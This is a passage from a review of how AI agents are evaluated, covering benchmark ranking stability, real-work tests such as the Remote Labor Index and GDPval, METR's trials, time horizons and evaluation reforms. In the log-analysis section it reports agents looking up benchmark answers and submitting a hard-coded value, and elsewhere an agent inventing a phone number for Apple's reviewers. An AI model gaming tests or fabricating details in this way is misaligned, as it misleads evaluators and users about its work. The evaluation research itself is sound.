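Patel and colleagues propose to test the stability of rankings directly and to use the result in choosing agents. They define *predictive validity* as the correlation between agents' ranks on known tasks and their ranks on new ones. Their proposal concerns agents that help to run and maintain industrial equipment, and it has three criteria, from the mildest change to the strongest:

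- *Held-out scenarios.* Split a benchmark at random and see whether the ranking on one part predicts the ranking on the whole. Passing proves little, but failing is "damning".
- *Transfer between subsets.* Rank the agents on all kinds of equipment but one, such as chillers and compressors, and test them on the last, such as hydraulic pumps. Repeat this for each kind.
- *Adversarial changes.* Reword the requests, rename the machines, shift the dates or add irrelevant details. This resembles the robustness tests by the Princeton group and by Raj and colleagues, but looks at ranks instead of scores.

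In the terms of the holdout framework, these criteria cover new examples, new tasks and changed conditions, but not a whole new domain. Patel and colleagues would count a correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three as support for their view that leaderboards are a poor guide to deployment. They also require, among other conditions, that an agent from the top three drop out of the top five in at least 10% of the splits, and they promise to publish the position as refuted if the conditions fail.

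A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't by itself rank one agent above another. For that, Patel and colleagues suggest a score for each agent $c$:

$$PV(c) = \alpha \bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\text{IQR}_c.$$

Here $\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's average on known tasks, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies across the three criteria, and $\text{IQR}_c$ is the spread of the middle half of its task scores. The weights and final form of the formula are not yet fixed. Oddly, an agent whose rank improves on new tasks loses points for variability. Also, on pass/fail tasks, $\text{IQR}_c$ is zero both for an agent that passes 80% of them and for one that fails 80%.

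Patel and colleagues ran no new controlled experiment and describe the existing evidence as "too thin to confirm" their position. Their main data come from a 2025 competition with 149 teams, in which some entries received both a public score and a score on hidden tasks. The public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for 20 entries in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 entries in the execution track, the latter with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues treat the second figure as only suggestive. Ties at least partly explain why the first is not higher, since the 20 planning entries had only eight different public scores.

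They also cite the ImageNet study as a case in which ranks fell on new data, but the study, by Recht and colleagues, found that ranks largely held. The mistake matters because the study is the best-known evidence against the view they cite it to support. Cole and colleagues describe the result correctly.

A proper test would need many more agents. If the true correlation were 0.85, a sample of 13 agents could easily give anything from about 0.56 to 0.95, and a sample of 50 could still give anything from about 0.75 to 0.92. Running Claude Fable 5.2 through OWE-Bench, with eight attempts at each of 26 tasks, cost about $22,000 in model use at list prices. Testing fifty agents at that price would cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the new tasks.

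## Do benchmark gains show up in real work?

Even a benchmark task that no agent has seen before is tidier than most work. Someone has described it clearly, gathered the files and decided in advance what counts as success. An employee may get a vague request and a folder of outdated documents, and the job is finished only when a colleague or client accepts the result. Researchers have tested agents under increasingly realistic conditions. Success rates in these tests are usually much lower than on older benchmarks, but there is little evidence that they are rising more slowly.

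### Everyday errands

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tests agents on the kind of errand that people give a personal assistant. Developers based its 100 tasks on common patterns found by grouping more than 10 million real requests. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date. A language model grades 90 of the tasks against a list of criteria, and the other ten are graded by ordinary code tests. About half of the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

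The first version, in November 2026, covered 12 models in five scaffolds. A December revision covered 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%, and the average over all combinations of model and scaffold was 42.9%. Among the five best models, the choice of scaffold made about as much difference as the choice of model.

One task asks for a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one bistro as open, but a later email confirms that it has a private party that evening. Of 846 attempts, 828 (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 220 (26%) passed. 518 attempts failed solely because they did not name the files behind the recommendation. The request asked for those files, so the grader was right to mark the omission, but someone who only wanted to know where to eat would have been content with any of the 828 correct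 answers.

The all-or-nothing rule lowers scores considerably. The lists typically contain seven or eight criteria, so an agent that met each one independently 94% of the time would pass only $0.94^{7.5} \approx 63\%$ of tasks, which is about Astra's score. Whether such a score understates the agent's usefulness depends on which criteria it fails. On another task, 646 of 846 attempts failed the criterion that the plan account for picking up a child from school. Of all the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11% failed a safety criterion.

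The judge also makes mistakes. People who rechecked a sample of its verdicts on individual criteria overturned 16 of 80 fails and 12 of 198 passes. Even at the lower error rate for passes, more than a third of passing attempts would contain at least one wrong pass if these errors were spread evenly. Koc and colleagues did not compare verdicts on whole tasks, so it isn't clear whether the judge's errors raise or lower the overall scores.

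Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that about half of the failures in November involved leaving information out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75% of tasks and all three times on 49%. The article misreads these figures as a drop in accuracy when the test was repeated.

### Professional assignments

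*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on specialist work rather than errands. The Berkeley-led group asked more than 250 professionals in 55 fields to submit completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. One task is to set up and run a simulation of plastic flowing into a mould, and another is to rebuild Apple's 2024 accounts from its filings. Wherever possible, a program compares the agent's files with a reference that the agent can't see.

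This benchmark is the source of the claim, which spread in July 2026, that agents can do only one in four real work tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported a best result of 26.2% on 1,490 assignments. The benchmark does contain 1,490 tasks, but its paper's main results cover only the roughly 150 public ones. In a later version of the paper, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 24.0%.

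The same agent solves 82% of Terminal-Bench tasks but only 23.3% of the Berkeley tasks that run on Linux. The comparison shows that the Terminal-Bench score is a poor guide to specialist work. It doesn't show that the score was wrong, because the Berkeley tasks are longer and harder. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and traced about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. Agents that lacked specialist knowledge tended to write their own scripts when an expert would have used the proper software.

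Scores have since risen. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page shows Claude Opus 5.5 completing 38.2% of the original public tasks. It completed 15.8% of the 38 hardest tasks, of which most agents in the paper completed none. Its average score with partial credit was 63.2%, which means much of its failed work was partly right.

GPT-6.2 Astra leads a newer, 122-task version of the test with 47.5%. Opus 5.5 completed 43.4% of the tasks in the same set-up, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Only part of the rise from 38.2% to 47.5% is progress, because the new tasks seem slightly easier for most agents that attempted both sets.

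Any such average also depends on the mix of fields. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that agent benchmarks neglect management and law, although people in those fields do much of their work on computers. The newer Berkeley test covers all 55 fields but has 19 tasks in computing and mathematics and only two in law.

### Freelance projects and office documents

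The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that clients had paid professionals to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects in 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

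At launch the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In June 2026 the best rate was still only 4.17%, and Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index, did not expect "a rapid jump" (Human Resources Director, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, 2026). Less than three weeks later the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a rate of 16.1%.

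The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a slightly lower figure of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. In the same round, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The Center had also improved the set-up, giving agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The jump therefore reflects both better models and better support, and the Center gives no results for older models in the new set-up.

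Judging this work takes skill. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it on older AI models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

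OpenAI's GDPval makes a similar comparison with very different results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and published 220 of them. Experts in each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

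GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the model's work with that of professionals and count a tie as success. But GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides from supplied background material, whereas many Remote Labor Index projects need 3D modelling, video or audio software, so no single percentage can describe how much professional work an agent can do.

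### Would maintainers accept the code?

Software has a natural test of whether work is good enough, because a project's maintainers must agree to merge a change before it becomes part of the program. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. Five models had written the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

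Maintainers can be harsh or inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

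Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, faults that tests do not measure. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the reported problem, which better tests might have caught. The mix of faults differed between models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which test scores largely miss.

The agents were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and could not revise its work after review, as human contributors usually do. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The agents also had an advantage, because the maintainers normally require new tests but ignored their absence here.

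The study gives only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. But when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study also predates the 2026 models.

### Trials with working developers

Even a patch worth merging can take up more of a developer's time than it saves. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

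In one study of software developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. At the time, the best models were solving about half of SWE-bench Verified. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for an assistant to contribute, and their projects had high standards. The result may not apply to beginners or to people working on unfamiliar code, but it does show that users can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

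METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Negative numbers in the table mean that AI saved time.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a benefit, but both intervals include zero. These estimates probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

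Suppose each of a developer's tasks takes two hours by hand, and AI cuts half of them to one hour but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds every task that AI would speed up, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were poor evidence of how much more. It decided to redesign the experiment. The trials provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

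### Task length as a yardstick

Time horizons are meant to express benchmark results in a unit that employers understand. In terms of odds, METR's curve for an agent with a 50% horizon *h* and a task of length *t* is

$$\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Doubling a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by $2^\beta$. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. The curve thus predicts 40% success on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon.

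In its original 2025 paper, METR checked whether its tasks were too tidy. Its researchers rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a situation that changes during the task or mistakes that can't be undone. Agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas METR judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. But agents had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. As in the merge study, the level of performance clearly differed, but there was no solid evidence that the rate of improvement did.

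"Human time" also depends on who does the task. Contractors METR paid to fix issues in its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success fit the contractors' times better than the staff's. A horizon of eight hours is thus closer to a day's work by a skilled newcomer, while an employee who knows the system might finish the same task in an hour or two.

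Outside software, task length may not predict how hard a task is for an agent. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and may have risen slightly. A professional can quickly transcribe music that an agent cannot transcribe, while an agent may take only minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours. The Center therefore chose not to calculate time horizons.

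The data are limited, since even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, spread over several ranges of length. Still, METR's 50% time horizon is meaningful only if success rates fall clearly as tasks get longer, and these projects don't show a clear decline. The horizon is best read as a measure for software and similar technical work.

### Delegated research at AI companies

AI companies' research is close to the work METR measures, so it offers a test of whether long time horizons carry over to real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI examined the research tasks its staff had given to agents. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

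With GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, METR's curve predicts

$$\left(\frac{40}{3}\right)^{0.6} \approx 4.7,$$

or 83% success on a three-hour task. OpenAI's 46% instead implies a horizon of a little over two hours. Naam's complaint that benchmark horizons far exceed those in real research therefore has something to it.

The calculation is rough. It uses the steepness of another model's curve, and OpenAI's staff may have used a mix of agents. They may also have delegated tasks with vaguer instructions than METR's, or kept the easy tasks for themselves. But no plausible steepness closes the gap, because a steeper curve would predict an even higher success rate.

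Agents seem to have improved at real research roughly as fast as on METR's benchmark, though from a much lower starting point. On the same curve, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every three months, or every four and a half months with a $\beta$ of 1. On METR's benchmark, it doubles every 3.6 months. This comparison assumes that the delegated tasks stayed about equally hard.

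METR has also studied whether AI is speeding up AI development. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research.

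This evidence of a large practical effect comes from an outside evaluator rather than from users' own impressions, but it is indirect. Progress could have sped up for other reasons, such as more computing power, and the measure covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

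One explanation for these uneven results is that agents are most useful where people can check their work cheaply. Suppose a job takes a person *H* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking its work takes *V* hours. If the person tries the agent first and does the job by hand when it fails, the expected human time is $V + (1-p)H$. The agent saves time if

$$V < pH.$$

On the median project in the Remote Labor Index, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time saves effort if checking its work takes less than about 1.8 hours. At the June 2026 success rate of 4.17%, checking had to take less than 29 minutes. An agent with a low score can therefore still be useful, while one that is right 80% of the time wastes effort on a job that takes an hour to do and 50 minutes to check.

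The formula assumes that explaining the job takes no time, that failed work is worthless and that the check catches every error. It underestimates the agent's usefulness when failed work is partly correct, and overestimates it when errors get past the check.

Mathematics is the extreme case of work that is easy to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. People had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the right conjecture, but they didn't have to read the whole proof.

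Checks also make a low success rate tolerable. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That 9% success rate would look poor on a benchmark, but it still meant results on hundreds of open problems. Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could verify, so checking the others took more work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

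The explanation also fits the freelance projects, though they show that what matters is the effort of checking the work, not whether a computer can do it. Sehwag told *Human Resources Director* that evaluators sometimes preferred the agents' logos to the professionals'. A client can judge a logo in seconds, although no program can. A window design takes longer to check because somebody has to verify the measurements, and an attractive drawing with the wrong dimensions is worthless.

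Other results fit less well. Agents' Last Exam relies mostly on automatic graders, yet the best agents fail more than half of its tasks. Part of the reason is that the agent can't see the reference that the grader uses, whereas an agent writing a proof can check every attempt with Lean. Employers seldom have a reference either, because a reference would be the finished work they need. But a checker can't supply specialist knowledge, and the Berkeley group's study of failures suggests that many agents lacked the knowledge to choose a sound approach.

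OpenAI's figures also fit the explanation poorly. In October, its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users, even though programs can test the speed and output of such code. The coding tasks may have been harder. Agents may also do well on checkable tasks because of their training rather than because anyone checks the result.

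To separate these causes, researchers would have to give one agent the same jobs with and without a checker it can consult. The critic in the Remote Labor Index could serve as that checker. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved the agents' work, but gives no success rates for the same agents without it.

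## Which reforms of evaluation have been tried, and have they worked?

Many disputes about agents persist because evaluators used different scaffolds, left out costs or didn't check how an agent reached its answer. Besides the checklist for benchmark designers and the reliability metrics, researchers have tried four remedies: running many agents in one evaluation harness, having language models audit benchmarks, writing fresh or secret tasks, and studying a few long projects closely. Evaluators have learned things from all four that ordinary leaderboards missed, but adoption has been patchy.

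### One harness for many agents

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, addresses the lack of comparable results. Its developers, led by a group at Princeton, chose nine models and nine benchmarks. Earlier researchers had run four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

The group's harness accepts any agent with a small Python interface, runs it on hundreds of cloud machines at once, and logs every model call and its cost. Evaluations that used to take weeks now take hours. The group ran 21,730 rollouts on coding, web browsing, science and customer service for about $40,000, or just under $2 each.

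The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost. An agent is on the *frontier* if no other agent, or mixture of agents, is more accurate for the same money. Mixtures count because a buyer can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. Princeton University's *HAL* page reports that on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% for $15, while GPT-5 scored 35.2% for $42 in the same scaffold, so GPT-5 is off the frontier.

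On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on it for one of the eight it ran on, or three times when the frontier was based on tokens instead of dollars. The dollar results date quickly because prices change, and o3's price has fallen by 80% since its release. A very cheap agent can also be on the frontier while failing most of its tasks, so a buyer still has to decide how much accuracy the job needs.

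The best scaffold depended on the model. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a ranking that used only one scaffold would have favoured one company. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, they won 9 runs and lost 3. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

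The experiment shows that more reasoning effort doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but not that it usually reduces it. The most quoted finding, that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, rests on 21 of 36 comparisons in which accuracy was equal or lower. If more effort were equally likely to raise accuracy or not, at least 21 such results would occur about one time in five. The "high" setting for Claude models also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

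Newer results are also uneven. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which has 108 long computer tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 33.0% at medium effort, 36.9% at high, 33.3% at extra-high and 44.3% at maximum. With so few tasks, the dip at extra-high could be chance.

### What the logs contained

The developers used a language model to search 1,634 agent logs from three benchmarks for specified behaviours, including taking shortcuts and breaking instructions, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, the agent had found the official answer online. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet opening the benchmark's own page after finding it in a web search. DeepSeek V3, asked to reproduce a paper's results, could not open a file and submitted a hard-coded value. On flight-booking tasks,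 some agents paid with the wrong credit card.

The group also found a fault in τ-bench's own software through the logs. The official repository includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples, and some of these were real tasks from the benchmark. The group discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. Anyone else who used this agent would have had the same problem.

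In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, but a table of scores would not have shown them.

The paper promised two years of maintenance, including runs with new models. Princeton has since paused adding models so that it can work on reliability, and Claude Opus 4.5 is the newest model among the leaderboard's top results. Its results also showed a weakness of standard scaffolds. The best score on CORE-Bench Hard with the leaderboard's own scaffold had been 51.1%. Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors by hand, and Princeton then declared the benchmark solved.

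Use of the harness elsewhere seems modest. Its GitHub repository has 281 stars, a rough measure of developers' interest, according to SourcePulse's *hal-harness* page. Another framework, Harbor, has had some success, and Google's benchmark for Android programming moved to it in July 2026, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026). But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that developers also use Harbor to train models. Because a shared format makes tasks easier to run, it also makes them easier to train on.

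### Language models as auditors

Human review of benchmarks is slow and misses faults. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard, which uses a language model to look for contradictions before anyone runs an agent. For each task, the model compares the instructions, the reference solution, the grading program and a description of the computer set-up with one another. It then merges findings that a single repair would fix, and gives each finding with evidence, a severity and a confidence level.

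BenchGuard, which looks for defects in benchmarks, was first tested on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that had already been through several rounds of expert review. One task's instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another task asked for molecules in a chemical notation, but the grader checked for drug names. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 such defects. However, BenchGuard had found all 12 itself, so this count can't show how many defects it misses.

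BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allowed a better test. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, correcting 24 separate faults. Five models then audited the same 50 tasks:

| Auditor | Faults matched exactly (of 24) | All findings | Findings that matched no known fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | 79 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | 30 | $2.31 |
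| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | 78 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | 45 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | 40 | $3.64 |
| All five pooled | 20 | 383 | 272 | $14.38 |

The pooled hit rate was 83.3%, compared with 54.2% for the best single model. Counting only faults that at least three models had matched exactly would have cut the pooled rate to 45.8%. An exact match required the same underlying cause, not just the same task.

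The high hit rate came with 272 extra findings. Tu and colleagues sorted them in under an hour and judged that 24 described serious contradictions, in five tasks. One question asked about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seemed to belong to a zebra finch. In another task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts had overlooked and all five models flagged. Most of the other 248 findings were harmless, such as objections to a defensible scientific choice. If the five tasks are faulty, some of the apparent false alarms were faults the experts had missed, but nobody outside the team has confirmed them.

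BenchGuard's audits also need checking. A language model decided which of its findings matched the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues checked the exact matches by hand and found no mistakes, but two other models used as judges counted 19 and 17 exact matches instead of 20. BenchGuard's confidence levels are not calibrated, and its designers want a person to approve every repair.

The ScienceAgentBench team has adopted BenchGuard and released a repaired version of its benchmark. The reported scores, all for small Qwen models, changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points. Tu and colleagues have not yet tested BenchGuard on web browsing, interactive tools or the repair of whole software projects, so it remains untested on most of the benchmarks in this debate.

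Language models are less dependable when they have to write an evaluation from scratch. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had coding assistants write evaluation programs for 20 agents. Only 17.5% of the programs ran and gave meaningful results the first time. Adding instructions from evaluation experts, code templates and current documentation raised this to 65%. Without that help, the assistants often planned to assess an answer's meaning but then wrote code that counted keywords.

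Claude Opus 4.5 judged the results and agreed with the majority of three human experts on the overall winner in 39 of 40 cases. But the experts preferred the improved system in about 80% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would also have agreed with them most of the time. Claude's agreement with the experts on separate aspects of quality was 75%.

### Private, refreshed and generated tasks

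Auditing can fix faulty tasks, but contamination requires new tasks that can't have been in the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about those flaws in training, so it built an internal version of the benchmark using flaws from the previous three months.

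Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for faults. Several groups could audit SWE-bench Pro because its 731 tasks were public. If 30% of a private benchmark's tasks were broken, outsiders would probably conclude that the tasks were just hard.

Refreshing the tasks also makes it harder to measure progress. Suppose an agent scores 60% on the spring tasks and its successor scores 70% on the autumn tasks. If the old agent would score 65% on the autumn tasks, only half of the 10-point gain comes from the new agent being better. To find that out, evaluators have to pay to run the old agent again, and its underlying model may have changed. The Princeton group found that some providers switch to a different model under the same name without notice.

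A program can also generate new versions of a task, such as airline requests with different names, dates and fares. This takes little effort and keeps the difficulty roughly constant. It stops an agent from reciting a memorized answer, but not from relying on a rule that fits every version, as STeP did on WebArena. Kapoor and colleagues raise a similar objection to holdouts in general, that developers may train models on tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones.

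New tasks may also have to be harder than the old ones. OpenAI's scores on the abstract reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 99.9% between one model and its successor, according to The Next Web (2026). New puzzles of the same difficulty would be of little use for measuring the next model.

Some precautions still let outsiders check evaluations. Princeton encrypts its agent logs so that programs collecting training data from the web can't read them, but gives visitors the software to decrypt them. Evaluators can also publish secret material once it no longer needs to be secret.

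### Studying a few long tasks

Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to supplement benchmarks with *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent attempts one or a few projects that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting. People may help with incidental obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA, and researchers read the logs instead of computing an average score. The method is meant for messy work that no program can grade, and for finding out what agents can do at their best.

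In the group's first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. Kapoor and colleagues describe the run in detail in their essay version of the paper.

The agent needed avoidable help once, when it couldn't find login details it already had. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the team noticed only afterwards. The app's sound switch doesn't work. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was spent on making and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking every few minutes whether Apple had approved it. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers could soon submit large numbers of apps this way.

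Kapoor and colleagues accept that such small samples can't rank agents. Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%. If each makes one attempt, the better agent wins 35% of the time, loses 15% of the time, and ties the other half. One success in one attempt is also weak evidence of reliability, since it rules out only success rates below 5% with 95% confidence. But it is enough to justify a warning to Apple, because it shows that the task is possible.

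The group's second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), combined this approach with secret questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers gave their questions to an agent and then reviewed its work as if for a conference. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. It did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

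The logs show that in both runs the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its budget unspent. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance, and it responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, made nearly all the same mistakes when it attempted one of the papers.

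The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. METR dealt with a similar problem by having software maintainers review human-written patches too. Reviewers here could likewise grade a second human team's attempt, but producing it could take that team months.

Blind peer review would remove some of the bias, but it is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones accepted.

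Because the questions were kept secret, outsiders were again limited in what they could check. One of the two papers became public after the experiment, so Kirgis and colleagues released the agent's work on it, but they are withholding the detailed logs for the other.

AI companies publish accounts of single long projects, but usually without much detail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call one of Google's "effectively a press release". They still think evaluating agents on single long projects is worthwhile if researchers follow stricter rules. The rules Kapoor and colleagues propose include stating what the test measures, recording every human intervention, publishing the logs and reporting the cost.

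### What companies now report

Companies have adopted some of the easier reforms. For its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic normally averaged scores over five trials at maximum reasoning effort, according to Digital Applied (2026). Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) to say that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at high effort, not maximum. For Fable 5.1, Vellum lists standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on a test of scientific work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so chance can't explain the gain.

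Comparisons between companies remain weak. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their own reports instead of rerunning the models. According to a table in R&D World (2026), GPT-5.5 got its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so the table partly compares complete agents rather than models.

In the same table, Mythos 5 scores 88.0% and Fable 5 scores 84.3%, although both have the same weights. Fable 5 has a safety filter that passes some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of its trials, so its score partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that outside evaluators had to decide whether to include those answers. They could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

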